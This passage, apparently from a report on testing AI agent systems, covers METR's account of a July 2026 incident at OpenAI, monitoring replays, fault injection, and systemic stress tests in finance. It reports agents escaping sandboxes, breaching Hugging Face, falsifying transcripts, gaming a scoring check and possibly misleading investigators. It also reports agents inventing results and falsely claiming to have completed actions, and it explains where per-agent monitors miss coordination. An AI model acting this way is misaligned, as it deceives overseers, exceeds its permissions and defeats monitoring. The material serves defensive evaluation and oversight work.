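The weakest part of the method is the analysis. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a lot of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to take on the viewpoint of the agents they read about, which could make the group seem better coordinated or less deceptive than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the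 agents in the incident, and METR cannot rule out that it misled the investigators. Some agents in the incident also falsified small parts of their transcripts, which is another reason to keep tamper-evident logs where agents cannot reach them.

The main counts are more reliable than the accounts of motives and plans, because the messages on the board exist independently of any agent's summary and the investigators could sample them. Figures that depend on classifying messages, such as one agent's 10% share of assignments, are rougher, as METR notes.

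### OpenAI's replay of the incident

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system, which the company expanded after the incident. Lightweight detectors first examine the model's internal activations. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the monitored agent's whole history. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before a person receives an alert.

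OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with this system running. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents first escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

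The claim is plausible because the largest gap in July was in coverage. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in these evaluations, so even a mediocre monitor might have detected something. Business Today also reports one live result from September, when the system flagged another agent's escape to the internet within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

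But OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no independent group has published a check of it. OpenAI built the expanded system knowing what had happened in July, which makes the incident an easy test case. Detecting one known incident also doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert every half hour would have passed the same test, and OpenAI's post gives no detection rates. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring over the summer, but only the version from before the expansion.

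A replay of recorded activity can't show how staff would have responded. They did not stop the evaluation after the 27 June alert. Diario TI reports that false alarms still prevent OpenAI from running round-the-clock alerts for all its systems. Only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night, and most others go out in working hours. The attack on Hugging Face happened on a Saturday. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would make the outcome depend less on who is on duty.

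The replay is weakest as evidence about behaviour between agents. As described, the layers examine one agent's activations, reasoning and history, and none compares records across agents. Individual agents leaving their sandbox may have triggered the alert. If so, the layers could still miss agents that coordinate without leaving it. A better test would mix the July records with weeks of ordinary evaluations, add cases of coordination prepared by outsiders, and count missed cases and false alarms.

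## How to stress-test interacting components by injecting faults

Most of the methods so far rely on unusual behaviour occurring in ordinary operation, but some of the conditions that provoke it are rare. The shop's payment service may lose a confirmation only a few times a month, and perhaps never while the order database is also slow. Fault injection means deliberately causing a controlled failure at a chosen point to see how the system responds. The shop can use it to lose a confirmation while the database is slow, on a quiet morning, and repeat the test 200 times.

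Chaos engineering, a practice that began at Netflix, turns fault injection into a series of experiments on a whole system. Each experiment has these steps:

1. State the system's normal behaviour in measurable terms.
2. Predict that this behaviour will hold despite a particular fault.
3. Limit the possible damage, for example with test accounts and a rule for stopping.
4. Inject one fault.
5. Compare the results with matched runs, which are the same in every respect except that they contain no fault.
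6. Combine faults that the system withstood separately.

Agents sometimes fail even when no fault is injected, so matched fault-free runs are essential for comparison. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent their fault-free runs through the same interception software as the runs with faults, but set it to change nothing, so the software itself could not explain a difference. They also checked that each fault took effect. Of 16,200 planned faults, 318 did not, and they left those runs out of the analysis.

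To judge a combination of faults, the shop needs to know what to expect if the faults do not interact. If S₀ is the success rate without faults and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the rates under each fault alone, the expected rate under all three is

S₀ × (S₁/S₀) × (S₂/S₀) × (S₃/S₀)

In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) tested several groups of agents on building programs with graphical interfaces. With no faults injected, one group, EvoMAC, completed 72.8% of the tasks. It completed 48.0% when the researchers terminated agents at random, 52.2% when they corrupted the agents' prompts and 63.7% when they corrupted the agents' outputs. The formula predicts 30% for all three faults together. The measured rate was 24%, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the result does not clearly show that the faults made each other worse. A rate far below the prediction would point to an interaction that no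 single-fault test could reveal.

### What normal behaviour must include

The cloud provider AWS recommends monthly experiments of this kind. According to its *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, a company should write down which fallback it expects to take over, how much degradation it accepts and how long recovery may take. An agent can meet all three criteria and still do harm because, unlike a web server, it can keep working by inventing a missing result, using a tool outside its declared scope or telling a customer that it has done something it hasn't.

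In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) asked a programming agent to fetch data from a service that refused access and write a result file. The agent reported the refusal in four of six runs with one model and three of six with a larger one. It wrote a result file anyway in two runs with the first model and three with the second, and must have made up the results. When the researchers added a note saying that the agent could not fix the error and should tell the user, it told the user in all 12 runs. The sample is tiny, but a test that checked only for a finished file would have counted the invented results as successes.

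Fault tests should also measure whether a system carries out unauthorised actions. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested several versions of a program that carries out agents' actions. In 100 cases where the authorisation was invalid or out of date, a version that went ahead anyway carried out every action, while the versions that stopped carried out none. A test that measured only availability would have favoured the version that went ahead.

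For the refund agent, the shop could define normal behaviour as follows.

| Property | What to measure | Limit during a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Share of cases that get a reply within a minute | At least 95% |
| Authority | Payments or data access outside the declared scope | None |
| Single effect | Orders refunded more than once | None |
| Truthful reports | Replies about a refund that contradict the payment service's log | None |
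| Escalation | Cases with an unknown outcome that reach an employee within an hour | All |

A limit of zero double payments is hard to confirm by testing. If 200 runs produce none, the rule of three still puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate at 1.5%.

### Where to inject faults

A fault can occur at any point where one component depends on another. The table gives an example of each main type of fault at five such points in the shop.

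| Point | Delay | Loss | Duplication | Plausible but wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | The model takes 40 seconds to answer | The reply is empty | The agent receives its previous reply again | The reply breaks off before the exception to a rule |
| Tool call | The order database answers after the agent has given up | The payment service pays, but its confirmation disappears | The payment service receives one request twice | The database returns an old delivery date |
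| Message between agents | The note about a refund arrives after the new kettle has left | The note never arrives | The replacement agent receives the note twice | The note arrives without the line about the refund |
| Memory | A new entry becomes readable only an hour later | The entry about an earlier refund disappears | One complaint appears as two | The agent reads last year's refund policy |
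| Whole agent | The refund agent stops for five minutes | It crashes halfway through a case | Two copies take the same case | A copy starts with another agent's instructions |

Existing tools cover some of these points. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages, and records traces at the same points. The tool marks each injected fault in the trace, so an engineer can compare a faulty run with a normal one and find where they diverge. *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* (AgentChaos) presents a tool that alters the model service's replies before they reach the agent, without changing the agent's code.

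How often a fault occurs also matters. AgentChaos can inject a fault once, on every call, on a random 30% of calls, or only on the first three calls. Six types of fault, two targets (a reply's text or the tool calls in it) and these four patterns make 48 settings. Another 17 settings combine faults or fix their position, bringing the total to 65.

### A payment that times out after it has gone through

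In this test, the simulated payment service transfers 45 euros to the customer and then does not respond. After ten seconds the agent receives a timeout error. The agent would receive the same error if the payment had never happened, so the shop has to run both versions of the test.

| The agent's reaction | If the payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pays again | The customer receives 90 euros | The customer receives 45 euros |
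| Reports the refund as paid | The report is true by luck | The report is false |
| Reports that the refund failed | The report is false | The report is true, but the customer has no money |
| Looks up the payment, then decides | Correct | Correct |

An agent that always retries would pass a test that used only the right-hand column. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes concurrent research in which Sun built such pairs of indistinguishable situations from 81 software engineering templates. By contrast, *The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) describes a test in which engineers delay an agent's calls to a bank by five seconds, and it defines failure as a reported timeout on a transaction that the bank did not process. The shop would lose more money in the opposite case.

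Final results can also hide a repeated action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that a check before each retry significantly reduced duplicates in every setting it tested. Without the check, agents given the task of recording an invoice usually succeeded but often recorded it more than once. The shop should therefore count the entries in the payment service's log, not just check whether the customer got a refund.

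One protection is an idempotency key, a unique number that the agent's software attaches to a request. If the payment service receives the same number again, it doesn't pay a second time. Xu tested this and related safeguards with 96 stored model responses and a test service that kept its own record of every action. When a crash followed a completed action, or when a request arrived twice, the simpler versions of the program repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases and the fully protected version in none. In a later test with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 cases and the fully protected version again in none.

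In that later test, the simple versions repeated every alert and ticket update, but they never repeated a change to a case's status, because the test service rejected the change once the case had left its earlier state. A payment service that rejected a second refund on the same order would protect the shop in a similar way, regardless of how the agent behaved.

Xu switched off the step in which the program queries the service about an unfinished action after a failure. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 known cases of a crash after the action, the program could not determine whether the action had taken place. The results of *UndoBench* (2026) seem to conflict with this. Its recovery score was 33% when only the agent's side tried to prevent duplicates and 97% when every service recognised repeated requests, with no duplicates in 960 runs. The results probably differ because an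 agent that can safely resend a request gets the outcome from the response, whereas Xu's program did not repeat unfinished actions.

Xu's complete version, which had full protection, handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When it could not write its log, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The preprint covers one program on single machines, and no model ran during the trials, so the results show what the surrounding software can prevent but not how an agent reacts to a timeout.

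Benchmarks can reward the wrong reaction to a fault. Woo and colleagues count repeating a call as the correct response to a temporary error, which is reasonable for the read-only tools in their controlled tests. But they warn that a timeout alone does not show that a payment failed. An agent that has learned to score well by retrying could pay the shop's customers twice.

### Visible and silent failures

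A timeout is a visible failure, because the agent receives a message that something went wrong. In a silent failure, the reply looks normal, but its content is incomplete, outdated or false. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected both kinds into agents' tool calls. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials with explicit errors, but in only 58.8% of 374 trials with corrupted data. The second figure overstates how well they detected corrupted data, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked properly.

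*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap. Its agents passed about nine in ten tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about half of those in which the tool returned bad data. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) argues for testing the whole chain from the agent through its connecting software to the tool, because a silent failure can't always be traced to the tool.

Zhou and colleagues studied faults in messages between agents. They ran 100 tasks, including website administration and software repair, with three models and three arrangements of agents, and successfully injected 15,882 faults. About 80% of these runs failed. For 8,335 of the failures, the records were complete enough to tell whether there had been an immediate sign of trouble. Of these, 20.7% had shown none, but the share depended heavily on the fault.

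| Fault | Share of failures without an immediate sign |
|---|---|
| A message arrives with required content missing | 76.2% |
| A message arrives with altered content | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| A request never arrives | 2.3% |
| The final handoff arrives too late or never | 0% |

In the shop, the top row corresponds to a note from the refund agent that leaves out the refund. The replacement agent has no sign that anything is missing, so it ships a new kettle.

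The 80% failure rate warrants some caution because the scoring was strict. Some tasks counted as successful only if the expected evidence reached the deciding agent, and in one published example, a run with the right answer was scored as a failure.

Giving the deciding agent a second, direct route to the evidence made the largest difference. With this route, 53% of runs with a fault succeeded, compared with about 3% when the agents worked in a chain or under a supervisor without it. The direct route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so it was bound to help with faults in the final handoff. It changed the success rate by less than one percentage point for earlier faults. It also barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs in the chain and 16.6% with the second route.

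Runs were also more likely to succeed when agents could obtain lost information again. In the administration tasks, 82 of 110 runs with one model received a later result after a tool's answer had gone missing. Of those 82, 74 succeeded, while the other 28 runs all failed. Zhou and colleagues also tested two protections, each of which fixed failures that the other did not. Resending messages and suppressing duplicates repaired lost and repeated messages, while checking the content and fetching it again repaired incomplete and altered ones. Forwarding another copy of the same corrupted message did not help, so the replacement agent should check the payment log itself instead of asking the refund agent to repeat its note.

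### Where the results disagree

Incomplete replies appear almost harmless in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) but very harmful in other work. Gupta gave two types of agent 20 tasks, such as booking a flight or handling a return, and ran each task twice under each kind of fault. At the same fault-rate setting, the agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete replies, 96.25% with a mixture of faults and 93.75% when tools refused calls because of a call limit. In AgentChaos, by contrast, cutting off replies lowered success more than any other injected fault.

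"Partial" means different things in these studies. Gupta shortened the replies of tools in simple tasks, where an agent could often ask again. AgentChaos shortened the model's output, and Zhou and colleagues removed the fields that the final decision depended on. The differences between Gupta's four figures may also be due to chance. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst differ by one failure against five, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Gupta also reports that faults at this setting lowered success by 7.5 to 10 points. That is hard to reconcile with 96.25% success under mixed faults, since about 97% of runs succeeded without any faults.

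AgentChaos and Zhou et al. both conclude that the arrangement of agents matters more than the model. AgentChaos reports its results on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, as the average fall in success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
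| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

The project's own figures show that the ranking of the four systems changes with the model, although the project claims it is identical with all four models. MapCoder, which passes work down a fixed line from planner to coder to debugger, is the most fragile with every model. EvoMAC is the most robust with Claude but the second most fragile with each of the other models. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that long chains without a second route are fragile. For a single agent, the model can matter a good deal, since the five combinations of model and agent design in *AgentCheck* passed between 77 and 105 of 120 tests.

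The project's documentation also describes faults that alter content as the most dangerous in practice, but in its results, shortened replies did the most harm and garbled characters did the least.

### Using injected faults to test the monitoring

The shop can also inject faults to test whether its detectors catch them. Since it knows when and where each fault occurred, it can measure the detectors' sensitivity without waiting for real incidents. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that injects faults into five agent systems. It removes every marker of the injection from the traces, then tests whether a diagnostic method can identify the fault and where it occurred.

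Existing methods are still weak at diagnosing faults. AgentChaos reports that they named the right type of fault in fewer than 53% of cases and the right step in fewer than 56%. They recognised shortened replies, the most harmful fault, only 4.3% of the time, and developers tended to blame the model's ability instead. As with the planted errors in failure attribution, a detector that does well on injected faults may still miss natural ones.

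### How failures compound

Small failure rates add up over a long task, because the success rates of independent steps multiply, as they do in exact-match scoring. For 20 steps at 98%, this gives

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

To complete 95% of such tasks, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. Retrying each failed step once would raise the completion rate to about 99% if failures were independent, because both attempts would fail only 0.04% of the time. But if the payment service is down for an hour, the retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt.

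Retries can then make the problem worse. Suppose the agent tries a payment up to four times, each of its attempts passes through a gateway that also tries four times, and the gateway uses a software library that does the same. If the payment service doesn't respond, one refund can produce

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls

With 1,000 customers waiting, a service already under strain could receive 64,000 calls, even though each layer's logs show only four attempts per request. Allowing retries in just one layer would reduce the total to 4,000.

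Errors can also cause further errors. Suppose one false entry in a customer's record leads other agents to write R further false entries on average, and each of those has the same effect. For R below 1, the expected total, including the first entry, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This comes to 5 entries at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95. At R = 1 or above, the expected total has no finite limit unless something else stops the spread. The shop can estimate R in a test copy of its system by planting false entries and counting all the false entries that result, including the planted ones. If 50 planted entries lead to a total of 250, then R = 1 − 50/250 = 0.8. Near 1 the estimate has to be precise, because an R between 0.92 and 0.98 means a total of 12.5 to 50 for each planted entry. The formula also assumes that R stays constant, but in practice it may fall as employees start to notice the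 errors.

Delays can grow too. Seyedghorban and colleagues injected a single one-second delay and measured how much longer the whole task took. In a simple two-agent system, it took 1.05 seconds longer when they delayed a model call and 1.30 seconds longer when they delayed a message. In ChatDev, a larger team of programming agents, the average increases were 48 and 59 seconds. The medians were only 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the averages. Some of the increase could be ordinary variation, since two runs of a long programming task can easily differ by a minute without any fault.

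### Comparing matched runs

Suppose the shop runs 200 tasks once with a fault and once without it.

| | Succeeds without the fault | Fails without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with the fault** | 130 | 12 |
| **Fails with the fault** | 30 | 28 |

The failure rate is 20% without the fault and 29% with it. The 158 tasks that ended the same way both times say nothing about the direction of the fault's effect. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 42. If the fault had no effect, about half of them should have failed only with the fault and half only without it. Where b and c are the two counts, the test statistic is

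(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) ≈ 7.7

A value this large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.0055, or 0.008 by an exact calculation, so the fault very probably does harm. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated samples would give weaker evidence, with a probability of about 0.04. Agents vary from run to run, as the 12 tasks that failed only without the fault show, so an engineer who counted only the 30 that failed only with it would overestimate the damage.

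The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The best estimate is 9 percentage points, but the true figure could be between about 3 and 15. The shop should also compare each property of normal behaviour separately, because a fault might leave the success rate unchanged while doubling the number of false reports to customers.

Repeating one task many times provides weaker evidence than testing many tasks, and counting the repeats as independent can greatly exaggerate certainty. Xu's comparison of repeated actions after lost or delayed replies has a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ if every trial counts as independent. But the trials reused 12 cases. The fully protected version did better in eight and equally well in the other four, and counting by case gives a p-value of about 0.008. Xu offers this second calculation only as an illustration.

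### Limits of injected faults

Testers can inject only faults they have thought of. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on incidents in 1,774 repositories of software that connects agents to tools. This is better than guessing, but it leaves out unreported faults. Fault injection can still expose emergent behaviour because agents can respond to a familiar fault in a new way.

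Simulated tools also differ from real ones, sometimes in ways that change the result. Woo and colleagues left a temporary error in a tool's reply and found that five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When they removed the failed call and put the same error in a separate note, these models nearly always responded correctly. If the shop's simulator words or places a timeout differently from the real payment service, the test may measure how the agent reacts to the simulator. The shop should copy real error messages from its logs and periodically check the simulator against the real service.

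Tests on the live system avoid this difference but can do harm. Gupta recommends using the ReliabilityBench framework only before deployment, whereas chaos engineers traditionally test in production because a copy lacks real traffic. The shop could compromise by hiding the confirmation of 12 of its 1,200 daily refunds, stopping at the first double payment and having an employee check all 12 cases the same day. At 45 euros per refund, the shop would risk at most 540 euros a day if no case were paid more than twice. It should not inject false content into real customers' cases, because those customers would receive false answers. The shop also needs to tell the payment provider about the test, because the provider's staff may otherwise treat it as an attack.

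### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in production, or it may focus on how it is scored. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Both models and people found tests easier to recognise in records of agents' work than in ordinary chats. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

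METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI provides more recent evidence. The agents' long effort to defeat a scoring check shows that they knew someone was scoring them and acted on that knowledge. An agent may not react the same way to a simulated timeout, which gives it less reason to suspect a test.

The shop can remove obvious clues that the agent is being tested, such as a database with only five customers or an order number like "TEST-001". *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* marks each injected reply with a special header, which helps engineers tell injected faults from real ones. The software has to keep such a marker out of anything the agent reads. Reviewers can also search the agent's stated reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none proves little, because that reasoning often omits what influenced the model.

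Real faults provide a better check. Suppose the agent looks up the payment before retrying in 96 of 100 simulated timeouts, but in only 28 of 40 real ones, according to the decision records. The simulation then overstates how careful the agent is. The agent may recognise the test, or the simulated cases may be easier. To separate these explanations, the shop can rebuild the 40 real cases in the simulator and run them again. If the agent looks up the payment in nearly all of these too, easier cases do not explain the gap, and the shop should look for other differences between the simulator and the live system.

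## Stress tests across organisations that use the same models

The shop can inject faults into its own system, but it shares suppliers with companies it has never dealt with. Suppose ten payment firms are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, the chance that all ten are down at once is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If every outage comes from one cloud service that all ten rent, they are all down 1% of the time, or nearly 88 hours a year. Each firm records 99% uptime in both cases, so none of them can detect the shared risk by monitoring only itself.

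A shared supplier can also slow recovery. If it can restore 20 clients a day, a firm that fails alone recovers within a day, but when 200 firms fail together, the last one waits ten days. A recovery test at a single firm would not reveal the longer wait.

A systemic stress test examines how a shock spreads through interacting components or organisations, rather than how one of them copes alone. Financial regulators have long used stress tests, and financial firms share many dependencies. According to European Central Bank (ECB) data reported in Portfolio.hu's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026), about a fifth of major incidents at banks between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 began at outside providers. These incidents were not necessarily related to AI, and the figure does not show how many affected several banks at once.

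### The steps of a financial stress test

A conventional stress test gives one bank a scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates whether its capital would cover the losses. A system-wide test adds the effects that firms have on each other. Suppose ten identical funds each hold bonds worth £100 million, bought with £80 million of borrowed money and £20 million of their own capital. Their lenders allow them to hold up to five times their capital. (The figures are invented.)

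1. **Scenario.** Bad news lowers the price of the bonds by 5%.
2. **First losses.** Each fund loses £5 million, a quarter of its capital. It can still pay its debts, so a test of one fund could end here with a pass.
3. **Reaction.** With £15 million of capital, each fund may hold only £75 million of bonds. It has £95 million left and sells £20 million.
4. **Feedback.** The ten funds sell £200 million in total. If every £80 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, it falls by another 2.5%.
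5. **Second-round losses.** The new fall costs each fund a further £1.9 million, which forces more sales, and the calculation returns to step 3.

If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further g%, then g is 0.5 in the first round. When g stays constant, the rounds add up in the same way as the false entries in the fault tests:

total fall = 5% / (1 − g)

| g | Total fall |
|---|---|
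| 0.2 | 6.25% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 50% |

In practice g changes as the crisis develops. The funds have fewer bonds to sell in each round, so a round-by-round calculation gives a total fall of about 8.9% instead of 10%. But if the lenders reacted to the first fall by cutting the limit to four times capital, each fund would sell £35 million instead of £20 million, and g would start at nearly 0.9.

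The first system-wide exercise run by the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, was a simulation in several rounds, in which firms learned of each other's actions and could react. According to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, investors withdrew money from funds, which then sold assets. Banks meanwhile tightened their lending by offering shorter loans, lending less against the same collateral and choosing borrowers more carefully. A fund that tested itself alone might have assumed that it could go on borrowing.

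The speed of sales matters too. In autumn 2022, insurers and pension funds sold UK government bonds within a week, which overwhelmed the market until the Bank of England intervened. Hedge funds sold about twice as much in spring 2026, but over a month, and the market kept working. Pension-related funds had also built larger reserves by 2026 and other investors were willing to buy, so speed was not the only difference.

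### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

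This rapid resale raised trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. Because the program aimed to sell 9% of trading volume, a rise in volume from 10,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute would increase its sales from 900 to 3,600 a minute, even if no additional investor wanted to keep the contracts.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied and began to recover. But many automated traders had paused or withdrawn from trading in individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a cent or less.

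The main dispute is over the role of the large order. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during its execution, and that the program sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. These figures do not refute the regulators' account, because total volume includes contracts that traders passed back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while long-term investors sold about 30,000 more than they bought. So the order was large compared with the imbalance that other traders had to absorb.

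In 2015, US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but his influence on the crash is disputed too, because his program had stopped placing such orders shortly before the steepest fall.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. A firm that compared its program with a baseline would probably have seen nothing unusual. The danger came from the programs' ordinary behaviour combined with a large order and a shortage of buyers.

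### How similar agents could strengthen the feedback

The size of g depends on how many traders sell and how many buy when the price falls. Suppose 100 equally large funds react to a fall, and g rises by 0.01 for each seller beyond the number of buyers. If 60 sell and 40 buy, g is 0.2, and a 5% fall grows to 6.25%. If most of the funds use the same model and 90 sell while 10 buy, g is 0.8 and the fall reaches 25%, even if none of the agents malfunctions.

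Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has raised a related concern about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has also warned that trading agents could collude.

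Experiments so far have had mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues had language models play a trading game that often produces bubbles and crashes when people play it. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's true value, which is evidence against herding, but their strategies varied less than those of human traders.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and less on market trends than people had. When explicitly told to maximise profit, however, they could be led to follow the herd where this was the rational choice.

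Agents that rely on their own information avoid selling together only if that information differs. Researchers can give each agent a separate private signal in a laboratory, but in a real market a thousand agents may read the same news report within a second, reach the same conclusion and sell together without copying one another. Neither experiment measured g in such a market, and both used models that companies have since replaced.

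The effect may also be small for now because few firms let agents trade alone. In the Bank's July report, the Financial Policy Committee concluded that trading firms use their more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the results of a survey across financial services by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, and only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. Only 105 firms completed it, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe only the participants.

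### The Bank of England's work in 2026

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests, and that the Treasury place major AI and cloud companies under the regime for "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. This regime lets regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could endanger the financial system.

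The Bank rejected the accusation on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable and listed work already under way, but she described adding AI to the Bank's existing tests and did not promise a separate one for AI. She also confirmed that the Treasury had not yet designated any critical third party. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, replied that the Bank was tackling the problem "to some extent" and criticised the Treasury more sharply (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). The government said it expected to make its first designation decisions during the year.

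| Work | Status | Published material |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis of AI investment and adoption | Under way in April | A monitoring framework and three indicative cyber scenarios, July |
| Simulations of herding | Launched in June | Aims and an outline of the method |
| AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests | In preparation | Two attack scenarios for firms' own tests, from an industry group that the Bank co-chairs |
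| System-wide exercise on private markets | Due to finish in 2027 | A scenario that includes a fall in AI valuations |
| Survey of AI use in finance | Finished | Results, October |

The herding simulations are the most relevant to emergent behaviour. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announces a joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. The project will place language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes decisions more or less alike. The announcement also lists tests of amplification under stress and of possible interventions, but it contains no results.

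The three cyber scenarios concern shared weaknesses. In the mildest, defenders stay ahead of attackers but must repair software constantly, and some repairs cause outages. In the middle one, large firms protect themselves well, but a fault or a precautionary shutdown at a common supplier disrupts several of them together. In the worst, attackers exploit the same weakness at many firms, and suppliers may not be able to help all their clients at once.

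Breeden said similarly in her June speech that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely and improve their tests of it. She also asked whether banks should be able to take over each other's basic functions in an emergency, and whether markets need safeguards that would limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. These are options to explore, not yet policy. The five-second pause of 2010 suggests that such a safeguard can work, but individual shares kept falling after the pause in futures, so a safeguard may need to cover linked markets together. A halt also stops firms that urgently need cash from selling.

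The Bank of England is considering AI as one option for its next system-wide exercise but has not decided, according to unnamed sources cited in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In September, Governor Andrew Bailey argued that understanding, testing and establishing points of intervention should come before formal regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. In the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee cited recent incidents as evidence that groups of agents, as well as individual ones, are hard to control.

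### Applying the method to other sectors

The five steps apply wherever organisations affect each other through something they share. Suppose 300 shops run their refund agents on the same model, and an update makes the agents retry payments too often. The shared payment service slows down, more payments time out, and the agents retry again. If each excess call leads to another 0.8 calls, 10,000 excess calls grow to 50,000 in total. Unlike a market price, a service has a fixed capacity, so g may stay close to zero until the service is full and then jump.

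Other sectors mostly lack the data for such a test. The Bank could compare the bond sales of 2022 and 2026 because financial firms report their trades to regulators, but the shops don't report their agents' actions to anyone. A regulator or industry body would need at least the following from each firm.

| Data | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Model, version and date of the last change | How many firms would one faulty update affect? |
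| Cloud service and other suppliers behind the model | Do firms with different models still share a supplier? |
| Number of actions per hour, by type | Are agents at many firms changing their behaviour together? |
| Limits and automatic reactions, such as retries | What will each agent do when the others react? |
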